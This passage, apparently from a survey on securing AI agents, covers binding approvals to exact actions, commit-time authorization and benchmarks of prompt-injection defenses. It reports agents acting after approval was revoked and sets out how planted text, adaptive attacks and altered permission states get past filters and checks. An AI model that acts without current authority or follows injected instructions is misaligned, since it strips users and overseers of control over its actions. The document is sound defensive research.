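### Binding an approval to the exact action

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) proposes software that sits between the agent and the machine and ties each approval to one action. The software intercepts the command, works out what it does and shows that to the user, because an agent under an attacker's influence can describe a harmful command as harmless. When the user approves, the software stores a hash of the command, a short code calculated from its full content. Before execution, it recalculates the hash and refuses the command if the hash has changed.

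In Weng's tests, the software refused all three commands that an attacker had swapped in after approval. Three cases show that the mechanism works, but not much more. Weng also assumes that every action passes through this software, but the prototype doesn't enforce that.

Working out what a command does is harder. Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 documented ways to abuse ordinary programs, and it let 10% pass without a warning. It also marked 87% of 28,798 ordinary example commands as impossible to inspect, so a user would face constant questions. Trusting more programs would reduce the questions but let more abuse through.

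Even an unchanged command can have a different effect from the one the user expected. For example, a command to delete all inactive accounts selects them only when it runs, and the selection may have changed since the user approved the command. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this "stale consent" and recommends that the user approve the effect instead, which its software determines through a dry run. Current products often fail even to keep the approved action unchanged. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, audited ten systems for running agents. In four of the eight where they could measure it, the action could change after approval, for example through a hook or an altered conversation history.

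### The five parts of a justification

Santos-Grueiro's proposal, *commit-time authorization*, combines an exact approval with a check at the last moment. The service that carries out an action must find a complete justification for it at the *commit*, the point after which it can no longer withhold the effect. A justification for changing the status of a support ticket, number 42, can have five parts:

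1. The *grant* is an approval that is still in force and names this exact change.
2. The *premises* are the facts on which the approval depends, such as that the ticket is at version 7.
3. The *dependencies* are the steps that have to finish first, such as another agent's review.
4. The *binding* shows that the request matches the grant, with the same ticket, operation and content.
5. The *eligibility* condition requires that nobody has cancelled the line of work that produced the request.

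A policy can omit the premises, dependencies or eligibility condition where they don't apply, but it always needs a grant and a binding.

All the parts also have to come from the same justification. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, making it version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8 and then revokes it, but approval 3 is still on record.

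| | Still in force? | Names the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval 3** | Yes | No |
| **Approval 4** | No | Yes |

A careless service might check separately whether any approval is in force and whether any claim names the current version. Approval 3 passes the first test and approval 4 passes the second, so the service changes the ticket, although no approval in force covers version 8. Commit-time authorization prevents this by requiring every part to be valid in the same justification, whereas the careless service lets each part be valid in a different one. To enforce this requirement, each claim carries the identifier of the justification it belongs to.

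This mix-up appears only in cases Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in any of the 17 advisories. It could become more likely as companies keep approvals, ticket versions and agents' progress in separate services that each report only their own facts.

### The check and the write in one step

Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, first selects a complete justification for an action. The service then checks it again inside the same database transaction as the write, so a revocation can't happen between the check and the write. If a user has given two independent approvals and withdraws one, the action can still go ahead under the other.

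Approvals and tickets often belong to different services, which can't share a transaction. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation that covers one exact change, works once and soon expires. If the manager withdraws the approval after that, the ticket service can still make that one change until the reservation expires. Any difference between the two services' clocks can extend this period.

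CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical time for deciding on a request. The complete process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than one on average. The comparison system also checked authority at the commit, so these figures measure the time added by CommitGate's way of checking, not the time added by introducing such a check to a service that had none.

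### Five models and a withdrawn approval

This machinery might be unnecessary if an agent noticed a change and stopped on its own. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a record. The instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or altered a condition. Some agents received no signal, some received a factual notice, and others had a tool to look up the current status.

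The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority and nothing outside the model prevented it.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

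Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some of the requests.

The column without a signal overstates the models' failures, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no tool that could have revealed the change. In the other 14, reading the record again would have revealed it, but each of the four models with complete data still acted without authority in 8 to 13 of those runs. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while the other models did so in half of their runs or fewer.

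A notice worked well for the three strongest models if it arrived in time. Most of Qwen's failures after a notice happened because it had sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it. A service can't rely on notices, because a user can always withdraw an approval just after the agent last checked.

When the service itself checked permissions at the commit, it allowed no unauthorized changes, but the design guaranteed this result because the service and the scoring used the same rule. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In a separate test with the coding agent OpenHands, the three strongest models tried to publish code after the test had silently revoked their approval. The service refused all 12 attempts. In 11 of them, the agent then published to a test environment, as its instructions suggested, using a separate approval it had for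 that environment.

Ordinary benchmarks can miss this problem. Santos-Grueiro revoked a customer's permission partway through three tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. Four of the models still changed the customer's account in every run, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it compares only the final state of the database.

### Changes made by attackers and by everyone else

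Most of these tests involve no attacker, only someone who cancels a request, changes jobs or edits a record while the agent is working. An agent can also invalidate an approval it was given. In tests with LangChain, a common toolkit for building agents, all five models combined two writes that a reviewer had approved for the same version of a ticket. The first write created a new version, so the approval for the second no longer applied, but LangChain carried out both.

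Changes like a cancelled request usually happen at times unrelated to the agent's actions, so shortening the gap between check and action reduces the risk roughly in proportion. Suppose the relevant permissions change once in an eight-hour day, at a random time, and each action follows its check by ten seconds. The chance that the change falls between a given action and its check is 10 ÷ 28,800, or about 1 in 2,900. With a one-second gap, it is about 1 in 29,000.

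An attacker can change these odds. Planted text can lead an agent to delay an action, or to prepare it early and finish it later. A hostile web page can also change after the agent has chosen where to click, so that a click on the same spot does something else. A one-second gap is enough if the attacker controls what happens during it. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this fault in browser agents. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that it was common and exploitable in ten open-source browser agents.

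An attacker can also change the permission state itself, in which case a more recent check may give a worse answer. After the attack on Copilot's settings, a fresh check would have shown that commands needed no approval, while an administrator's old snapshot would have been closer to what the user wanted. Repeating a check only helps if the agent can't write to the records that the check reads. Asking the agent to review the request again is no substitute. When the consent page in Hossen's browser tests included an instruction to review the details before approving, Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved the attacker's request in all ten runs.

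Short-lived tokens and event messages work for permission changes that an honest user or administrator makes, because someone reports the change and wants it to take effect. To defend against changes that an attacker causes, a service needs exact approvals, an atomic check and a permission state that the agent can't alter.

### What a fresh check can't repair

Checking permissions more often doesn't fix a policy that was wrong from the start. Santos-Grueiro shows that an incomplete policy permits a forbidden effect even with an atomic check at the commit. In EchoLeak, Copilot's permissions allowed every step, so the attack would have passed a check before each one. Pollishetty and Cargill found that approval can't stop effects that the policy already allows.

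Checking each action more often also doesn't reveal harm that builds up across several permitted actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval prompt repeat the user's original restriction, show the exact action and recipient, and state the combined effect of this action and the earlier ones.

A later check also cannot undo what has already happened. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the effect of revoking access depends on how far an operation has progressed. Revoking access to a database prevents further reads, but the agent may keep copies of what it has read, which need their own controls. Once the agent has submitted a request, only the service executing the request can still stop it. Nobody can recall information that has reached its recipient. For an agent that handles secrets, the most important check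 is therefore the one made before the data leaves.

Sometimes nobody knows how far an operation has progressed. If a purchase request times out, the purchase may still have gone through. An agent with valid permission to buy one item may then retry and buy a second. In the example with Emily, the access system avoids this by returning the original tracking number when a request is repeated.

### Evidence on how often to check

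None of these studies measures how often real agents act on outdated permissions. Companies that run agents could find out from their logs. For each action, they would need to record when the last check happened, when the effect became permanent, and when anyone changed a permission or a fact it depended on. They could then calculate how many actions with outdated permissions would have been allowed under one check per session, five-minute tokens, a check at each call, or a check at the commit. They would need to count reads, messages and payments separately because the harm from each is so different.

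Such logs would mostly capture ordinary changes. To learn about attackers, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with planted text that tries to delay actions or alter the records the check reads, and with an attacker who knows when the checks happen. They would also need to find out how many commercial services can check an approval in the same step as a write, since an agent's developer can't add that from outside. If outdated actions were rare and mostly reads, five-minute tokens would be enough for much of an agent's work. Payments, publications and access changes would still justify a check at the commit wherever the service can provide one, because a single outdated action can do lasting harm and the check takes a fraction of a second.

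## How the checks perform under attack and what they cost

Even a check that runs at the right moment is of little use if an attacker can get a harmful action past it, or if it blocks so much legitimate work that people switch it off. Researchers usually measure both problems with a benchmark, which is a set of simulated tasks and attacks. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, and *task utility* is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with the defense in place. Checks outside the model resist attacks much better than filters and prompts do, but several of them greatly reduce task utility when the agent's tasks are less predictable.

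### AgentDojo and AgentDyn

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) simulates a bank account, a Slack workspace, a travel service and an office with e-mail and files, each with its own tools. The benchmark pairs user tasks with attacker goals and plants the attacker's instruction in something the agent will read during the task. Afterwards, a program inspects the simulated accounts. If the attacker wanted a payment, the attack counts as successful only if the money has moved. If the agent requests the payment but its harness refuses, the attack counts as failed, even though the planted text steered the model. A second program checks whether the agent also completed the user's task.

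*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this setup is too easy for some defenses. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to choose new steps after seeing some results. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a certain file, for example, the agent can plan from the start to read the file and then send the money. A defense can therefore score well by blocking every action outside the first plan. AgentDojo's data also contains few helpful instructions, so a filter can remove every instruction it finds with little effect on the agent's work.

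The AgentDyn benchmark has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. All require replanning, and each includes at least one useful third-party instruction, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. Tasks average 7.1 steps and involve about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps and one or two applications in AgentDojo. The benchmark has 28 attacker goals and 560 attack cases.

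### Attacks that adapt to the defense

Both benchmarks come with fixed attack text, so a filter can learn to recognize its wording without getting better at recognizing attacks in general. Li and colleagues also suspect that developers have trained newer models on the best-known attack template, so they ran their main comparison on slightly older models.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead revises the attack over up to six rounds. A second language model looks at the most successful attempts so far, suggests why they worked and writes a new one. The program then tries it on several user tasks and counts the successes. The attacker sees only whether an attempt succeeded and doesn't know which defense the agent uses.

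On AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped every attack with the fixed text, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. The attack success rate against DataFilter, another filter, rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Only 7.7% of the adapted attacks succeeded against Progent, which checks each call against rules. CaMeL, which fixes its plan before reading data and tracks where the data came from, was the most effective defense overall. Changing an attack's wording doesn't help against CaMeL as long as its policies are correct. DRIFT also derives a plan and restrictions from the user's request, but it uses a language model to judge instructions as the agent works. The success rate against it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%, and Ma and colleagues found that adapting attacks generally helped more against defenses that, like DRIFT, have a learned component.

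Two of AutoDojo's six authors also helped design PIGuard and DRIFT, which makes the poor results for those two defenses more credible.

The attacker's chances also depended on how much the user left open. Ma and colleagues compared three kinds of task: those that specify everything, those that name an action but leave details such as the recipient to a document, and those that leave the action itself to the document, such as working through a to-do list. Against PIGuard, adapted attacks succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open. On a to-do list, an attacker can write the harmful step as an ordinary entry, so it lacks the features that a filter for suspicious instructions detects. Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% for all three kinds of task. On many of the tasks that left the action open, they had allowed only tools that read,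 so neither the attacker nor the user could get the agent to change anything.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses with full knowledge of how each one worked. According to Ma and colleagues, the attackers also had the models' weights and a great deal of computing power, and they brought the attack success rate back above 90% for many of the defenses. People often helped to write the attacks, so the test is hard to repeat. The twelve defenses relied on special prompts, extra training, filters or hidden comparisons such as MELON's second run of the model. None enforced a policy outside the model, as CaMeL and Progent do. The result is strong evidence against trusting a model or filter to recognize attacks. It doesn't show how checks outside the model would do against an attacker with the same resources, and AutoDojo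 is a much weaker test of those checks.

### AIRGuard as a prompt and as a guard

An experiment in *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on enforcing a policy instead of stating it. AIRGuard's principle is that outside content may inform an agent but can't authorize an action. It works out what kind of action a tool call is, what it acts on and what it would change, then checks whether the user's task or a trusted policy covers all three. For sensitive actions, it also estimates the risk. A high estimate can make the decision stricter, but it can never allow an action that the task doesn't cover. Like AARM, AIRGuard considers the session's earlier steps.

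Qin and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, a set of 150 tasks in code, files, finance, law and telecommunications. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time without a defense, 17% with the AIRGuard policy in the prompt, and 4% with the full guard. The agent completed 86% of legitimate tasks both without a defense and with the prompt, but only 75% with the full guard. A language model reviewed the legitimate tasks and flagged clear overcaution in 6%, such as refusing a proper request, so refusals may not explain the whole drop in completed tasks.

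Half of the 100 attack tasks used indirect prompt injection and the other half made the malicious request directly, so the 4% isn't a rate for indirect injection alone. The 75% is fairly imprecise because there were only 50 legitimate tasks.

AIRGuard reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36.3% to 5.5% on a second benchmark, AgentTrap, which hides attacks in the add-on skills and helper files that agents use. Zhuang is also the lead author of AgentTrap. In most of the attacks that still succeeded with two GPT models, AIRGuard did not classify the decisive action as dangerous.

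### Scores from different tests

The table lists each rate without the defense and then with it. Task utility is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.

| Defense | Source | Model | Benchmark | Attack success rate | Task utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 15.8% → 0.06% | 72.5% → 66.7% |
| SARA | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn | 16.1% → 0.17% | 65.0% → 56.0% |
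| SARA | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | AgentDojo | 33.3% → 0.62% | 87.7% → 81.2% |
| SARA | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | AgentDyn | 30.9% → 0.63% | 79.0% → 67.1% |
| CaMeL | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 15.8% → 0.11% | 72.5% → 40.9% |
| CaMeL | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDyn | 16.1% → 0.12% | 65.0% → 25.3% |
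| CaMeL | Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | AgentDyn | 37.8% → 0% | 53.3% → 0% |
| Progent | Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | AgentDyn | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| AgentCap | Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81.4% → 78.4% |
| AgentCap | Suresh and Gao | GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo | 33.2% → 0% | 7.2 points lower |
| AIRGuard | Qin and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | DTAP-150 | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
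| AIRGuard | *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* | GPT-4o-mini | AgentDojo | 15.8% → 13.3% | 72.5% → 65.6% |

Only rows with the same source, model and benchmark can be compared directly. Without a defense, for example, 15.8% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in SARA's evaluation, which averaged over four fixed templates, but 52.4% of AutoDojo's attacks did. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also date from 2024, so their undefended rates are out of date, as are Task Shield's results from that year. None of these comparisons included FIDES.

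In the SARA tests, SARA and CaMeL both stopped nearly all the attacks. SARA, which lets content fill in details of an authorized task, reduced utility by 6 to 12 percentage points across the four settings, while CaMeL reduced it by 16 to 40. But every attack used a fixed template, and parts of SARA depend on a language model's judgment, so its 0.63% attack success rate may not hold against attacks written specifically for it.

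Two tests of CaMeL on AgentDyn both showed a large loss in task completion, but the size of the loss differed. In Li and colleagues' tests, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of four models, because the tasks all require replanning and CaMeL writes its plan in advance. SARA's designers found that it completed a quarter to a half of the tasks. Their version of AgentDyn had 141 legitimate tasks instead of 60, and some of the additional ones may have suited a fixed plan.

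Estimates of how much Progent reduces an agent's ability to complete legitimate tasks vary even more. Ma and colleagues put the drop at no more than 7 points on AgentDojo. In Suresh and Gao's tests, a GPT-4o agent with Progent completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, about 13 points fewer than without a defense. On AgentDyn, the agent with Progent completed almost none. Li and colleagues explain that Progent has trouble choosing the right permissions among 30 or more tools, and that its mistakes accumulate until it has blocked almost every useful tool.

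Suresh and Gao's comparison of Progent with their own AgentCap isn't quite even, because a model drafted Progent's policies during each run, while they wrote AgentCap's beforehand, knowing the benchmark's user tasks. Their results come from single runs, and the analysis doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

AIRGuard did well in its own designers' tests but barely reduced attacks in tests by SARA's designers. The tests used different benchmarks and models, and a guard may need adjusting to each set of tools. Still, a buyer who saw only the first result would expect far more protection than the second suggests. Every source in the table comes from researchers who designed at least one of the defenses they tested.

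### A steered model and a harmful effect

An attack success rate can be low because the model ignored the planted text, a check blocked the action, or the agent was not capable enough to carry it out. For example, in SARA's evaluation, only 4.0% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B without a defense, partly because the model's tool calls often failed before an attack could take effect.

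*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) separates these causes with paired replay. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report, and planted text leads the model to request the report's deletion. The test saves that request, restores the files to their earlier state, and submits the same request under each permission system. Any difference in the outcome must come from the permissions, because the model's choice is the same every time.

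The experiment used 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and five small open models run locally. After reading the planted text, the models made 2,054 requests that went beyond the user's task. With a broad credential, the service carried out 1,649 of them, and with a credential limited to the task's actions and resources, it carried out none. The other 405 requests under the broad credential failed for reasons unrelated to any defense, though an ordinary benchmark might have counted them as blocked by one.

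The zero isn't surprising, because Hagverdiyev supplied the correct limits himself and the service enforced them. The test also shows how often the limits were needed. Depending on the model, 8.9% to 37.8% of decisions made after reading the text would have caused harm under the broad credential. The limited credentials refused none of the 2,463 requests that the task permitted. Two more elaborate versions, one that tied the credential to its holder and one that used a separate policy program, prevented no additional harm in these scenarios. Their designers built them for other threats, such as stolen credentials.

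Limits on actions and resources can't detect an action that is permitted but wrong. In an earlier trial, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the credential allowed it both times. Hagverdiyev also tried six AgentDojo tasks with one of the small models. Attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with the broad credential and in none of 24 with the limited one. But the agent completed only five or six of the user's tasks with either credential, so we can't conclude much about usefulness.

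### Whether more resistant models would be enough

If models rarely followed planted text, outside checks would seldom have anything to stop, and some models already seem close to that point. Without any defense, Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out the attacker's goal in 0.3% of Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo cases with the usual fixed attack.

The same model does much worse in other tests. On AgentTrap, also without a defense, 20.9% of attacks succeeded, and in Hossen's browser tests the model repeatedly approved an attacker's access request. Suresh and Gao ran AgentDojo on GPT-5.4, a newer model than GPT-4o, with its reasoning turned off, and a third of the attacks succeeded. A model's resistance on one benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict its resistance on another, particularly if developers have trained it on the first benchmark's attacks.

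Even a true rate of 0.3% would not protect against a patient attacker. If each attempt had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds would be

1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

An attacker who can post on public web pages or send e-mail can easily make that many attempts. One success may be enough if it loosens a setting, because later attacks then face weaker limits.

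A useful model may also be limited in how resistant it can become. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that training models to separate instructions from data misses attacks that manipulate the context and makes agents worse at responding properly to legitimate content. AgentDyn's checkout page, for example, is content that an agent should obey even though the user didn't write it.

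More resistant models weaken the case for checks that sharply reduce task utility. With Claude Haiku 4.5, DRIFT reduced it from 70.2% to 45.6%. A company whose agent does low-risk work might reasonably accept a small chance of an attack rather than lose about a third of its completed tasks. This reasoning doesn't apply to a narrow credential, which has almost no downside when its limits are right and works however the model behaves.

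### What the checks cost

Rule-based checks mostly take negligible time. Each AgentCap operation took less than 0.2 milliseconds, and the commit-time checks described earlier added less than 1 millisecond. In Hagverdiyev's tests, which all ran on one computer, a request to the service took about 2 milliseconds with a simple limited credential and 14 to 24 milliseconds with the separate policy program.

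Checks that consult a language model use more computation. On AgentDojo, an undefended agent made an average of 4.25 model calls per attack task. With SARA, the agent made 4.87 calls and SARA itself made another 2.42, which almost doubled the total text sent to the models. On AgentDyn, the text grew by a factor of 2.2 because SARA had more results to examine and the agent had to try another approach after each refusal. CaMeL sent slightly more text than SARA on AgentDojo, but in fewer calls. AIRGuard needed only about 16% more text than the undefended agent in the same tests, but it also gave little protection in them.

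The checks' main drawback is usually lost work, and how much is lost depends partly on how the agent responds to a refusal. In Hagverdiyev's tests, after the service refused a harmful request, one model always continued with a permitted step or stopped, while another did so only 54% of the time. On AgentDyn, Llama 3.3 70B's completion rate for legitimate tasks was 13 percentage points lower with SARA than without it. A stronger model can often find a permitted way to reach the same goal, so a check that seems too strict with a weak model may be acceptable with a stronger one.

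Designers can also accept weaker protection so that an agent completes more legitimate tasks. When SARA could no longer veto a call over a single unsupported argument, such as an unfamiliar recipient, the agent completed 2.5 percentage points more of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, but the attack success rate rose from 0.06% to 2.49%. That would be a bad tradeoff for an agent that makes payments but might suit one that only drafts documents.

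None of these studies measured the work of writing policies. Suresh and Gao had to write AgentCap's policies only once for each AgentDojo setting, because a benchmark's tools and tasks stay the same. A company would have to revise its policies whenever it connected a tool or gave the agent a new kind of task. Progent avoids most of this work by having a model write the policies, but its results on AgentDyn suggest that these policies block tasks users want done.

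Filters can be just as damaging. On AgentDyn, PIGuard reduced GPT-4o's utility from 53.3% to 10%, and ProtectAI reduced it to zero, because they couldn't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. Given how PIGuard did against AutoDojo, a developer who chose it would lose most of the agent's usefulness on open-ended tasks without gaining reliable protection.

### A test in which permissions can change

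These benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent misuses fixed permissions. AgentTrap includes some attacks on configuration files, but AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks typically end after a few steps, and each task starts afresh. SARA clears its record of what the user authorized after every task, and Suresh and Gao leave cross-session memory to future work. The attacks on Copilot, Kiro and Claude Code worked by changing settings that stayed in force, so high scores on these benchmarks are weak evidence of protection against those attacks.

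Two recent studies suggest that long sessions create further problems. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes a banking agent whose policy comes from the user's request. The software refused a recipient when it had the original request, but allowed the same recipient when it derived the policy from the summary that had replaced the conversation, even though no one had edited a setting. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines saved approvals that later match an action with a different meaning. Some attacks succeeded even when the saved approval had to match the exact action and resource, because the surrounding circumstances or the resource's contents had changed.

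A suitable test would run for hundreds of tool calls and let the agent edit settings, save approvals, connect tools and write to memory. Planted text might appear early and take effect much later. After each call, the testers could copy the environment and try a fixed list of forbidden actions in the copy. If one succeeded without the user having allowed it, the agent's effective permissions would have grown, even if the agent never used the new permission. The user would also make legitimate changes, such as connecting a calendar halfway through, so that a defense that froze every setting would lose utility.

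The attacks would have to adapt to each defense, as AutoDojo's do. People with no stake in any of the defenses should run the test, and the policies should come from administrators who know the tools but haven't seen the tasks. Paired replay could show how each check handles the same request, but only for one call at a time. Once one defense allows a settings change that another refuses, the two sessions have different permissions, and the testers have to follow each session to the end.
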